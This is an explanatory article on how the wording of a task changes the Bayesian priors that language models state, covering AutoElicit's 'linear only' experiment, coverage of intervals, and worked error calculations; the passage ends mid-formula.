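# How the Wording of a Task Changes a Language Model's Stated Priors

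## What is a stated prior, and how is one obtained from a language model?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data are examined. A cardiologist who has not yet opened a patient database still has some idea of how strongly age is associated with heart disease, and a prior expresses both that idea and the cardiologist's confidence in it as numbers. Statisticians obtain priors by interviewing experts, a procedure called elicitation. It is slow and expensive, partly because the experts usually need some training in probability first. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from much of the literature that experts rely on, so researchers have started asking them instead. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, were among the first to ask a model directly for the parameters of a distribution.

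A stated prior is the distribution a language model writes down when someone asks it for one. It depends on how the request describes the task, and sometimes on differences that carry no information. For example, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi found in *AutoElicit* (2025) that an equation can produce better priors than the same facts in sentences. Whether such a difference matters depends on how the prior affects inference once there is data.

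### Prior, data and posterior

Suppose a traveller wants to know how many minutes late a certain bus runs on average. Before taking it, she expects about one minute. She writes this prior as a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean is the centre of her prior, her best single estimate. The standard deviation is its width, which measures how far off she thinks the estimate could be. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 widths of the centre, so she is 95% sure the true average is between roughly 0 and 2 minutes.

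She then takes the bus four times, and it is 3 minutes late on average. Single trips scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these data into a posterior, the distribution she should hold afterwards. For a normal prior with centre $m$ and width $s$, and $n$ measurements with average $\bar{y}$ and scatter $\sigma$, the posterior is normal too, with

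$$\text{centre} = \frac{m/s^2 + n\bar{y}/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s^2 + n/\sigma^2}}.$$

The posterior's centre is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the average of the data. The weight on the prior is $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the prior's width, so halving the width quadruples the weight. Here both weights equal 4, so the posterior's centre is halfway between the two, at 2 minutes. The table compares her prior with two others, first after four trips and then after a hundred trips that also average 3 minutes late.

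| Prior | Posterior centre (width) after 4 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| centre 1, width 0.5 | 2.00 (0.35) | 2.92 (0.10) |
| centre 1, width 0.1 | 1.08 (0.10) | 2.00 (0.07) |
| centre 0, width 1 | 2.40 (0.45) | 2.97 (0.10) |

The first two priors have the same centre, but the narrow one does far more damage. After a hundred trips it still holds the estimate a full minute below the observed average, with a tiny width that suggests near certainty. The vague prior in the last row starts from a worse centre and ends closer to the data. (If the bus really ran one minute late, the narrow prior would be the best of the three. Confidence is only a fault when the centre is wrong.)

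### Coefficients, and a prior that is meant to say little

Most of the priors at issue here are for linear models. A linear model predicts a target $y$ from features $x_1, \dots, x_p$ by multiplying each feature by a number and adding up:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_px_p + \text{noise}.$$

Each of the coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_p$ is the change in the target when its feature rises by one and the others stay the same. In the artificial task that Capstick and colleagues built, $y = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ plus a little noise, the coefficients are 2, −1 and 1. When the target is a yes-or-no outcome, such as a diagnosis, the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds instead of the target itself.

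Raw coefficients depend on units, so the coefficient for age changes if age is recorded in months instead of years. Analysts therefore usually standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the patients' average age is 50 years with a standard deviation of 12, a 62-year-old gets the value 1, and a rise of one means twelve years. Coefficients for age and blood pressure are then on comparable scales, and one default prior can serve for all of them.

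That default is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is called an uninformative prior because it favours neither a positive nor a negative effect and allows for fairly large ones, and researchers judge a language model's answers against it. The name is somewhat misleading, because the prior can noticeably change an estimate. In the bus example it pulled the estimate from 3 down to 2.4, and a true coefficient of 2 lies just outside the prior's 95% interval. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) calls it "weak" and keeps the word "flat" for a prior ten times as wide. Still, a stated prior that does worse than this default leaves the analyst worse off, because the analyst could have used the default without asking a model.

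### Overconfidence and coverage

A prior is overconfident when its width is too small for the errors actually made. One bad miss can be bad luck, so the usual test takes many stated priors together and counts. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value: if $k$ out of $n$ intervals do, coverage is $k/n$. For 95% intervals coverage should come out near 95%. (Enormous intervals would reach 100% and be useless, so coverage means little without a look at the widths.)

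Language models do badly on this test. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who score extremely high on conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Coverage varies more for coefficients, where Zou and Liu found values from 10% to 100% with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The true coefficients of a real dataset are unknown, so Zou and Liu treated the coefficients fitted to all the available rows as the truth. Their main test problems have ten features or fewer, so the percentages are coarse.

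### The AutoElicit procedure

AutoElicit's behaviour under different task descriptions raised most clearly the question of how wording affects stated priors. Capstick and colleagues designed the method for medical prediction, where labelled examples are scarce and clinicians like linear models because they can read the coefficients.

1. A person writes one description of the task, in two parts. The system part tells the model what role to play, and the user part sets out the dataset and makes the request. Descriptive names for the features and the target help.
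2. A language model rewords each part ten times.
3. Every system part goes with every user part, which makes 100 combinations. Each combination goes to the model separately, and each reply contains a mean and a standard deviation for every feature.
4. For each feature, the 100 normal distributions become one mixture prior.
5. The analyst updates this prior with whatever data exist and uses the posterior to predict.

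The model receives no rows of data in the first four steps, so it can rely only on the description and what it learned in training.

For example, the system part of one prompt for the artificial task describes the model as a linear regression predictor and gives the equation linking the target to "feature 0", "feature 1" and "feature 2". The user part is written in the voice of a data scientist who has standardised the values. It repeats the equation, then asks the model to "guess" the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior for each feature, based on that feature's correlation with the target. According to the prompt, a positive mean suggests a positive correlation, and "a smaller standard deviation indicates higher confidence". The model must reply only in JSON, a machine-readable format.

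This prompt specifies whether a wider or narrower width means more confidence, but it gives no rule for choosing the width, such as a request that 95% of intervals contain the truth. It also has no option to answer "don't know". A model without relevant knowledge can only express that by returning something like the uninformative prior, as GPT-3.5-turbo did for many features of a heart disease dataset.

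The mixture in step 4 is a weighted sum of densities. If the $k$-th combination yields centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ for a feature, the prior for its coefficient $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to 1. Capstick and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution that treats every possible set of weights as equally likely, so no rewording has a built-in advantage.

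A mixture is not the same as an average of the answers. Its centre is the weighted average of the $\mu_k$, but its squared width is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k \pi_k(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2,$$

with $\bar{\mu}$ for the centre of the mixture. The second term is the disagreement between the rewordings. Suppose half of them give a centre of −0.5 and half +0.5, all with a width of 0.1. With equal weights the mixture has centre 0, width 0.51 and two separate peaks. Something close to this happened with a breast cancer dataset, where the prior for the average texture of a tumour image had two distinct peaks, as if the sign of the effect were in doubt. But if all the rewordings return the same narrow and wrong answer, the second term vanishes and the mixture is as narrow and as wrong as each of its parts. (The number 100 is a choice. Fewer rewordings mostly gave similar predictions.)

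Capstick and colleagues tried the procedure on the artificial task and five medical datasets, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On every task, priors from at least one of the three led to better predictions than the uninformative prior. The most convincing case is a private dataset on urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which cannot have been in any model's training data. A predictive model with a stated prior needed only about 15 labelled examples from this dataset to match the best accuracy under the uninformative prior, saving about 220 days of label collection. That saving is partly hypothetical, because the test drew its examples from the whole study rather than its first months. All the priors together cost $0.41 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $7.56 with GPT-4-turbo.

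### Other ways to ask

A mean and a standard deviation are one format among several. Hobor and colleagues ask for an estimate and the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval. Interviewers of human experts often ask for quantiles, such as the value that the expert thinks the quantity has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Another method has the expert distribute chips over bins, and the resulting histogram is the prior. Selby and colleagues based their prompts partly on these human protocols but had the model finish with a named distribution such as "Beta(1, 1)", which suits proportions because it runs from 0 to 1. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model choose the distribution. Across 178 questions about salaries, company funding and health, the models always chose a normal, beta or log-normal distribution, using the log-normal for lopsided quantities such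 as start-up valuations.

One probability is enough when the unknown is whether a single event will happen. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the model the evidence, asks for a number between 0 and 1, repeats the prompt five times per case, and averages the replies.

### Is the stated prior what the model believes?

A stated prior is text that a model produces in reply to a request, and the model's predictions may reflect quite different assumptions. Capstick and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5-turbo by working backwards from its predictions. They gave it 25 made-up sets of feature values, told it to predict the target as a linear model would, and fitted a linear model to the answers. The fitted coefficients are the ones GPT-3.5-turbo was in effect using. They repeated this five times for each of 100 wordings, and the resulting 500 sets of coefficients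 form a second prior, the one implied by the predictions.

To compare the two priors they used the energy statistic, which sets the typical distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other against the typical distance between two draws from the same distribution, and runs from 0 for identical distributions up to 1. In symbols it is

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert + \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert}{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert},$$

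where $X$ and $X'$ are draws from one prior and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. The results were 0.15 for hypothyroidism, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. For a sense of scale, two equally wide normal distributions for a single quantity give 0.15 when their centres are about 0.85 widths apart, and 0.39 at about 1.7 widths. (The real comparison covers all the coefficients at once and reacts to differences in width too, so this is only a rough guide.) These are not small gaps. The implied priors often sat close to zero, whereas the stated ones mostly committed to a direction.

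The difference between the model's stated priors and its predictions is clearest in the artificial task. When the prompt included the full equation, GPT-3.5-turbo stated narrow priors around the correct coefficients. But it did poorly when asked to predict targets from the same equation, and it seemed to avoid returning negative numbers.

Capstick and colleagues consider two explanations. The stated prior may misrepresent the model's knowledge, or the model may have the knowledge but fail to use it when predicting. They lean towards the second because the implied priors were so uninformative. That is plausible, and the results on the artificial task fit it. However, eliciting predictions required a different prompt from the one that asked for priors, so the difference in wording may explain some of the gap between the stated and implied priors.

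There is also no agreed way to obtain a model's "real" prior indirectly. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths infer GPT-4's prior from repeated predictions instead of asking for a distribution. For example, they ask how long a 51-year-old man will live, draw a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and ask again, repeating this for twelve rounds in each of 100 chains. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, the distribution of its answers converges to its prior. That assumption may not hold, since Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo followed Bayes' rule on some datasets and not on others.

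The gap between what models state and how they act has narrowed since GPT-3.5-turbo, at least for single probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. In all sixteen pairings of model and task, the decision contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected sixteen different answers and decisions per case and inferred the one degree of belief that best accounted for them. A single stated probability captured over 90% of that belief's predictive power in the best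 models and much less in weak ones. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a close match between reported and acted-on beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and a looser one in Llama 4. However, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed markedly from the choices it then made.

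All four studies concern the probability of one event or one choice. To state a prior over ten coefficients, a model must give twenty numbers about quantities that rarely appear in ordinary text. Good agreement on the single-probability task does not guarantee good agreement on this harder one.

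## What happened when a model was told more and more about one equation?

The coefficients in the artificial task $y = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ are 2, −1 and 1 by construction, so anyone can check a stated prior against them. The features have no meaning, so a language model cannot remember anything about them from its training and has only the prompt to go on. Capstick and colleagues added facts about the equation to the prompt one at a time and recorded how GPT-3.5-turbo's stated prior changed.

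### The five descriptions

The prompts number the features from zero, so "feature 0" is $x_1$, and its coefficient is $b_1$.

| Description | What the prompt gives | Coefficients this settles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | The target is a linear combination of the features | none |
| One effect | The same, and the target rises by 2 when feature 0 rises by 1 | $b_1$ |
| Two effects | The same, and the target falls by 1 when feature 1 rises by 1 | $b_1$, $b_2$ |
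| Three effects | The same, and the target rises by 1 when feature 2 rises by 1 | all three |
| Full equation | target = 2 × feature 0 − 1 × feature 1 + 1 × feature 2 | all three |

The last two rows contain the same information. A linear combination has no constant term, so someone with school algebra could write the equation from the three sentences. Any difference between the resulting priors therefore comes from how the facts are expressed.

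The "linear only" description adds almost no information. The request is for priors on the coefficients of a linear regression, so it already implies a linear relationship, and the uninformative prior assumes one too. A careful statistician given this description would not know the sign or size of any coefficient, and would give vague priors.

Each description went through the AutoElicit procedure with 100 rewordings, at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At 0.1, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so most of the variation between replies should come from the rewordings.

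Capstick and colleagues then generated data from the equation. They updated each prior with varying numbers of examples and used the posterior to predict targets that were not in those examples. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual targets. They repeated this on five splits of the data and included the uninformative prior for comparison.

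### The results

The first fact, the effect of feature 0, helped the most. Adding it cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 100, which corresponds to a factor of about 10 in the typical size of an error. Adding the effects of features 1 and 2 reduced the error further, but by much less. The full equation then produced a lower error than the three sentences, although it contained no additional information.

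"Linear only" did worse than the uninformative prior, so with this description asking the model was worse than not asking.

The experiment added the facts in only one order, so it doesn't show whether the first fact helped most because it came first or because it was about the most important feature. That fact was about feature 0, which has the largest coefficient. All three features vary equally, so their shares of the variation in the target are proportional to their squared coefficients, 4, 1 and 1, and feature 0 accounts for two thirds of it. Starting with feature 2 might have produced a more even series of gains.

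### A confident guess from almost nothing

To show what went wrong, the table gives the typical centre and width of the priors GPT-3.5-turbo stated for "linear only", and how many widths the truth lies from the centre.

| Coefficient | Truth | Stated centre | Stated width | 95% interval | Widths from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 12.5 |
| $b_2$ | −1 | −0.32 | 0.08 | −0.48 to −0.16 | 8.5 |
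| $b_3$ | 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.83 | about 3 |

None of the three intervals contains the true value. If the stated widths were right, a miss as large as the smallest one, for $b_3$, would happen only about once in 600 times. For $b_1$ the probability is around $10^{-35}$, which is too small for chance to explain the miss.

These figures are a little unfair to AutoElicit, because the analyst uses the mixture of all 100 replies, and the mixture is wider than a typical reply. The centres varied between rewordings by roughly 0.1 for $b_1$ and $b_2$ and by nearly 0.3 for $b_3$. With this disagreement included, the widths grow to about 0.17, 0.14 and 0.31, and the truth lies roughly 9, 5 and 1.4 widths away. The mixture's interval for $b_3$ now contains the true value. The other two are still hopeless. (The mixture need not have the shape of a normal distribution, so a distance in widths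 is only a rough guide to how improbable the truth was.)

The centres themselves were not bad, considering how little the model had to work with. Displacement is the distance between the centre of a prior and the true coefficients, taking all of them together. For "linear only" it is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.68^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 1.70,$$

while for the uninformative prior, with its centre at zero, it is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.45$. So GPT-3.5-turbo's best guess was closer to the truth than the default's. Without any data, an analyst who had to predict from the centre alone would have done better with the model's answer. The harm appears once there are data to learn from.

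### What the narrow width costs

A short calculation for one coefficient shows how a better centre can lead to a worse result. It needs five symbols:

- $\delta$ is the error of the prior's centre, meaning the centre minus the true coefficient.
- $\tau$ is the prior's width.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement.
- $n$ is the number of measurements.
- $w$ is the share of the posterior's centre that comes from the prior. The rest, $1 - w$, comes from the data.

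Rearranging the weights from the bus example gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}.$$

The posterior's centre therefore inherits a fraction $w$ of the prior's error, plus a fraction $1-w$ of the error in the data. The data are right on average, but noise scatters their estimate with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The expected squared error of the posterior's centre is the sum of the two contributions:

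$$\text{MSE} = w^2\delta^2 + (1-w)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^4\delta^2 + n\sigma^2\tau^4}{(\sigma^2 + n\tau^2)^2}.$$

Zou and Liu state this result for regression coefficients. It holds exactly when the analyst knows the size of the noise and the sample's features are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1.

For $b_1$, the stated prior has $\delta = -1.5$ and $\tau = 0.12$. With $\sigma = 1$ and five measurements, $n\tau^2 = 5 \times 0.0144 = 0.072$ and $w = 1/1.072 \approx 0.93$, so the posterior keeps 93% of the prior's error, or 1.40 out of 1.5. Squaring this gives 1.96, and the noise adds only 0.001. After five measurements, the analyst's estimate still averages about 0.6, with a width of 0.12, when the truth is 2.

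The uninformative prior starts with a larger error, $\delta = -2$, but its width of 1 makes $w$ only 1/6. A third of a unit of error remains, which contributes 0.11 when squared, and noise adds 0.14, for a total of 0.25. If GPT-3.5-turbo's prior kept its centre of 0.5 but had a width of 1 instead of 0.12, its total error would fall from 1.96 to 0.20, slightly lower than the uninformative prior's.

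The same calculation for all three coefficients gives the following errors. With features of this kind, the sum is also how much the coefficient errors add to a prediction's mean squared error.

| Prior | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated for "linear only" | 1.96 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Uninformative | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Stated centres, width 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

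The sums use unrounded values. The stated prior's total penalty is more than four times that of the uninformative prior. Keeping the stated centres but setting the width to 1 gives a lower penalty than either, so the stated prior does badly because of its width, not its centres. For $b_3$, the stated prior does slightly better than the default despite missing the truth by three widths, because a miss of 0.44 is small in absolute terms.

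Using the mixture's larger width of 0.17 for $b_1$ hardly helps. The error drops from 1.96 to about 1.7.

For a given error $\delta$, the formula is smallest when the width $\tau$ equals the size of $\delta$. The best width for a centre of 0.5 would therefore have been 1.5. GPT-3.5-turbo's width for $b_1$ was less than a tenth of that.

More data would eventually repair the estimate, but slowly. With $\sigma = 1$, a width of 0.12 carries as much weight as 69 measurements. The analyst would need about 140 measurements to bring the error for $b_1$ down to the 0.25 that the uninformative prior reaches after five. Zou and Liu also derive a rule for when a prior beats a completely flat one, which leaves the estimate entirely to the data. It does so as long as

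$$n(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2.$$

For the stated prior on $b_1$, the left side is $2.22n$, so the prior is already worse than a flat one at the first measurement. With the same centre and a width of 1, the left side is $0.25n$, and the prior is at least as good as a flat one for up to four measurements.

The worked example is only an illustration of the experiment. Five random examples will have somewhat correlated features, which the formula ignores. The errors also depend on how widely the features vary. If each feature ranged evenly from −5 to 5, for instance, its average square would be about 8.3 instead of 1, and each example would reveal about 8.3 times as much about the coefficients. To account for this, we can replace $n$ with $8.3n$ in the formula. With five examples and $\sigma = 1$, the error for $b_1$ would then be 0.88 under the stated prior and 0.025 under the uninformative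 one. Both errors would be smaller than before, but the ratio between them would grow from 8 to 35, because a wrong prior is a greater relative disadvantage when the data are more informative.

### Why the first fact helped so much

The hundredfold improvement looks odd given the same table. If the sentence about feature 0 had corrected $b_1$ perfectly and left the priors for $b_2$ and $b_3$ as they were, the sum would have fallen from 2.56 to about 0.60, a factor of about four. Using the mixture's widths gives a similar result.

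A factor of a hundred is possible only if the priors for the other two coefficients also improved, even though the added sentence did not mention features 1 and 2. GPT-3.5-turbo may have moved their centres closer to the truth, perhaps because one effect of size 2 suggested that the others were also larger than 0.3 or 0.5. Or it may have stated wider priors, which would have let the data correct the centres. In either case, the fact about one feature changed the priors for the others, so the gain from "one effect" includes more than the value of knowing $b_1$.

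### Were the signs a lucky guess?

GPT-3.5-turbo got all three signs right from "linear only" (positive, negative, positive). Three coin flips would match them one time in eight, so luck is a plausible explanation. The 100 rewordings don't make luck less likely, because the replies to them amount to one guess repeated many times. The rewordings all derive from one original text and went to one model, and the centres for $b_2$ varied by only about 0.1 around −0.32, so nearly every reply must have had the same sign.

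The plus, minus, plus pattern could also come from habit. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names and did not allow a model to answer zero, it filled in a fixed template based on each feature's position in the list. Such a template would match some equations by chance, and alternating signs are an easy default.

The remaining possibility is that the prompt gave away the signs. The sample prompt for this task mentions positive and negative correlations, but does not link either to a particular feature. Capstick and colleagues' project page shows the sentences added for one, two and three effects, but not the complete "linear only" prompt. If some of the rewordings had kept a minus sign from the full equation, "linear only" would have given the model more information than its name suggests. The prompt files belong with the experiment code in Capstick and colleagues' llm-elicited-priors repository,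 and reading them would settle the matter. Such a leak would make the centres less impressive, but the widths would still be far too small.

The sample prompt also creates a problem with units, because it asks for a guess based on correlations, which cannot exceed 1. In this task the correlations are $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$ for feature 0, −0.41 for feature 1 and 0.41 for feature 2. If the "linear only" prompt used the same words, GPT-3.5-turbo may have been guessing correlations. Its centres of 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56 would then be off by 2.6, 1.1 and 1.1 widths, which is still somewhat overconfident but far less so than a miss of 12.5 widths. This would not help the analyst, who needs coefficients and would put the numbers into the regression as they are.

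### One old model and one equation

The experiment tested one 2023 model on one equation with three features. The errors are read from curves on a plot, so "a hundredfold" is approximate, and the order of the five descriptions is more certain than the exact distances between them. The "linear only" priors are the firmest evidence because they are given as numbers, and the arithmetic above follows directly from them.

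Newer models can behave differently when the prompt gives no information about the features. Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1" and the description with a sentence with no content. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a centre of 0 and a width of 1 for every coefficient, every time. This is exactly the uninformative prior, so an analyst who used it would have been no worse off than without the model.

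Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave less cautious priors. Across 28 problems, its centres were at or near zero and its widths were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. In the worked example, a centre of 0 with those widths would produce an error for $b_1$ of between about 0.85 and 1.9, compared with 0.25 for the uninformative prior. That example is a hard test for such priors because its true coefficient is 2. In one of Zou and Liu's own problems, the true coefficients came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a width of 0.5 is only slightly too small.

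## Why would a model told only that a relationship is linear sound so sure?

GPT-3.5-turbo stated widths of about 0.1 for coefficients it had no way of knowing. This surprised Capstick and colleagues, who had expected a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They remark that the centres looked as if the model already knew the equation, but they don't explain the result. At least four explanations are plausible:

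- The prompt asks for a guess and offers no way to decline.
- The model fills gaps with numbers that look typical of regression coefficients.
- Language models state widths that are too small about almost everything.
- Calling the target "linear" suggests that someone already knows the relationship.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the one that accounts for the priors' centres may not account for their widths.

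### Could the model have declined?

The prompt's format left no room for "I don't know", but GPT-3.5-turbo could still have expressed uncertainty by answering 0 and 1, as it did for many features of the heart disease dataset.

It is doubtful that GPT-3.5-turbo's vague priors for the heart disease dataset show that it gives vague priors when it is unsure, though Capstick and colleagues find them reassuring for that reason. The dataset contains ordinary medical measurements, and GPT-3.5-turbo had memorised its first few rows. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1 both gave considerably better priors for it. GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore vague about a subject on which it had plenty of information, and confident about three unnamed features. If it used a standard deviation of 1 to express ignorance, we would expect it to be vague about the unnamed features and more confident about the medical ones. Mean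 0 and standard deviation 1 may simply be another stock answer, since they define the standard normal distribution taught in statistics textbooks.

Newer models sometimes decline to answer without being offered the option. Hobor and colleagues asked for three numbers per question, and some replies contained a refusal or a request for clarification instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable numbers for about a quarter of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed to answer fewer than 2%. Haiku was still poorly calibrated on the questions it did answer. Its intervals contained the true value only 9.5% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Opus. Letting a model decline might therefore remove some bad priors and leave the others as narrow as before.

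It may matter more whether the request says how vague the prior should be, since language models can state vague priors when asked for them. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus propose at least two sets of priors for the same statistical model, such as one "moderately informative" and one "weakly informative". The language models also had to justify every number and divide their confidence between the sets. For heart disease, ChatGPT and Gemini centred their weak priors at 0, and ChatGPT's were extremely wide.

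Riegler and colleagues scored the priors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a prior perfectly matches the estimates from the data and grows quickly when a prior gives little probability to values the data support.

| Model | Weak priors | Moderate priors | Confidence in the moderate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.07 | 2.15 | 65% |
| Gemini | 1.55 | 4.04 | 65% |
| ChatGPT | 4.19 | 2.38 | 60% |

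Claude and Gemini each assigned more confidence to the worse of their two sets of priors, which in both cases was the narrower one. ChatGPT's weak priors did badly because they were so wide. The AutoElicit prompt lets the model choose the width, and these results suggest that models often favor a prior that is too narrow.

### The same request without feature names

Zou and Liu came closest to repeating the "linear only" test on recent models. They audited whether stated priors help an analyst with very few rows of data, using claude-opus-4-7, a frontier model, and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small and cheap one. In a fixed prompt, they told the model to act as an expert statistician who cannot see the dataset. They asked for an "informative" normal prior for each coefficient, reflecting the model's "best guess of sign and magnitude", with one sentence of reasoning per feature and the numbers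 in JSON.

Every dataset goes through this procedure twice, first in a named version with the real feature names and a description of the data, and then in an anonymised version without either. Zou and Liu then fit linear models to small random samples, starting at 20 rows, and compare the resulting errors with those from priors centred at zero. The main datasets cover Californian housing, diabetes, breast cancer, an artificial task with random coefficients, and New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. Further public datasets and a few constructed problems bring the total to 28. Claude answered only for the main datasets other than New York, with three replies to each prompt.

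The anonymised version gives a model roughly the same information as "linear only": the analyst is fitting a linear regression, with no details about the features. It asks for a guess, if anything, more insistently. Yet Claude answered with the uninformative prior every time, and Gemini's centres stayed near zero, so a request for a guess is not enough to make these models confident. Claude's vagueness was also appropriate, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo's on heart disease, because Claude specified signs and sizes when the prompt included the feature names.

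### What happens when zero is forbidden

Zou and Liu then changed the anonymised prompt so that it no longer allowed a mean of zero, and gave it to Gemini for all 28 problems. They wanted to know whether the model had useful knowledge that it was holding back. It did not. Its answers followed a fixed pattern that depended on a feature's position in the list:

| Position | Usual sign | Share of draws with that sign |
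|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 100% |
| 2 | − | 94% |
| 3 | + | 95% |
| 4 | − | 83% |

The sizes started at about 0.20 and shrank down the list. The signs matched the true ones 52% of the time, which is about chance. On some datasets the pattern resembled the prior Gemini gave with the real names, but in those datasets the first column was also the main positive influence on the target.

The first three signs match those GPT-3.5-turbo gave for "linear only". The match could be luck, and GPT-3.5-turbo's sizes were larger and did not shrink down the list. Still, the match makes it more plausible that GPT-3.5-turbo got the signs right because it tends to produce that pattern.

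Most of the forced guesses did little damage. With 20 rows of data, they gave lower errors than the uninformative prior on 21 of the 28 problems, though the better classical priors still beat them on 20 of the 26 problems with a numerical target. The guesses beat the uninformative prior because most true coefficients in these datasets are small, so a narrow prior near zero is usually close to the truth even if its sign is wrong.

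The exceptions had large increases in prediction error. On an air quality dataset, where two features almost determine the target, the forced prior raised the error by 76%, compared with only 0.2% when the width was estimated from the data. The "linear only" prior failed in the same way.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The stated means look like textbook figures. In Zou and Liu's data, 98% of them are multiples of 0.05, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the second decimal place were arbitrary. The 306 means they examined take 28 distinct values. This shows that the models choose from a short list of familiar sizes rather than calculating an estimate for each coefficient. The rounding doesn't prove ignorance, since people round their guesses too.

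Hobor and colleagues found something similar with percentages. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The models seem to treat a health condition as rare when they lack information about how common it is. This works well for rare conditions, but for conditions that affect more than half the population, the models beat a fixed guess of 50% only 57.8% of the time.

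The typical size of a coefficient can be useful for setting the width of a prior. Zou and Liu report the overall length of each vector of true coefficients, and dividing it by the square root of the number of features gives the typical size. This is about 0.24 for the New York sales, 0.27 for diabetes and 0.53 for the Californian task with constructed coefficients. Someone who knew only that the features and target were standardised could sensibly state a centre of 0 and a width of 0.3 to 0.5, which is almost exactly what Gemini did. GPT-3.5-turbo's centres for "linear only" were between 0.3 and 0.6 in size, which is a similar range. It used the typical size as the centre of the prior instead of the width.

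There is also an excuse for GPT-3.5-turbo's sizes. The sample prompt states that "All the values have been standardised using z-scores", although Capstick and colleagues did not standardise the target. With uncorrelated features and a standardised target, the squared coefficients cannot add up to more than 1. The true ones add up to 6:

$$2^2 + (-1)^2 + 1^2 = 6.$$

GPT-3.5-turbo's centres give

$$0.50^2 + 0.32^2 + 0.56^2 \approx 0.67.$$

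If the "linear only" prompt contained the same sentence about standardisation, a coefficient of 2 would have looked impossible, and centres of this size were reasonable. Even Gemini's cautious prior would have missed badly here, because its width was 0.4 and a coefficient of 2 lies five widths from zero. But the sentence would not justify the widths, since a standardised target leaves the signs of the coefficients open.

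### Are stated widths too small about everything?

Hobor and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on interval widths. Their 400 questions were drawn equally from a personality survey, an American health survey, international health statistics, and data on jobs and salaries. They chose figures that have to be calculated from raw data and do not appear in published sources, so that a model could not recall the answer. For all eleven models, the 95% intervals contained the true figure less than half as often as they should have.

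Hobor and colleagues tested the nine models with adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model produces for itself before answering, at low, medium and high settings. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. Across the nine models, more effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates, but it did not significantly reduce error or increase how often the intervals contained the true value. The two models without a reasoning stage were similarly overconfident. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to fix the "linear only" priors.

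To compare these results with GPT-3.5-turbo's, we can convert coverage into a number of widths. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and that a model's widths are too small by a factor $k$. Its 95% intervals then contain the truth with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{k}\right) - 1,$$

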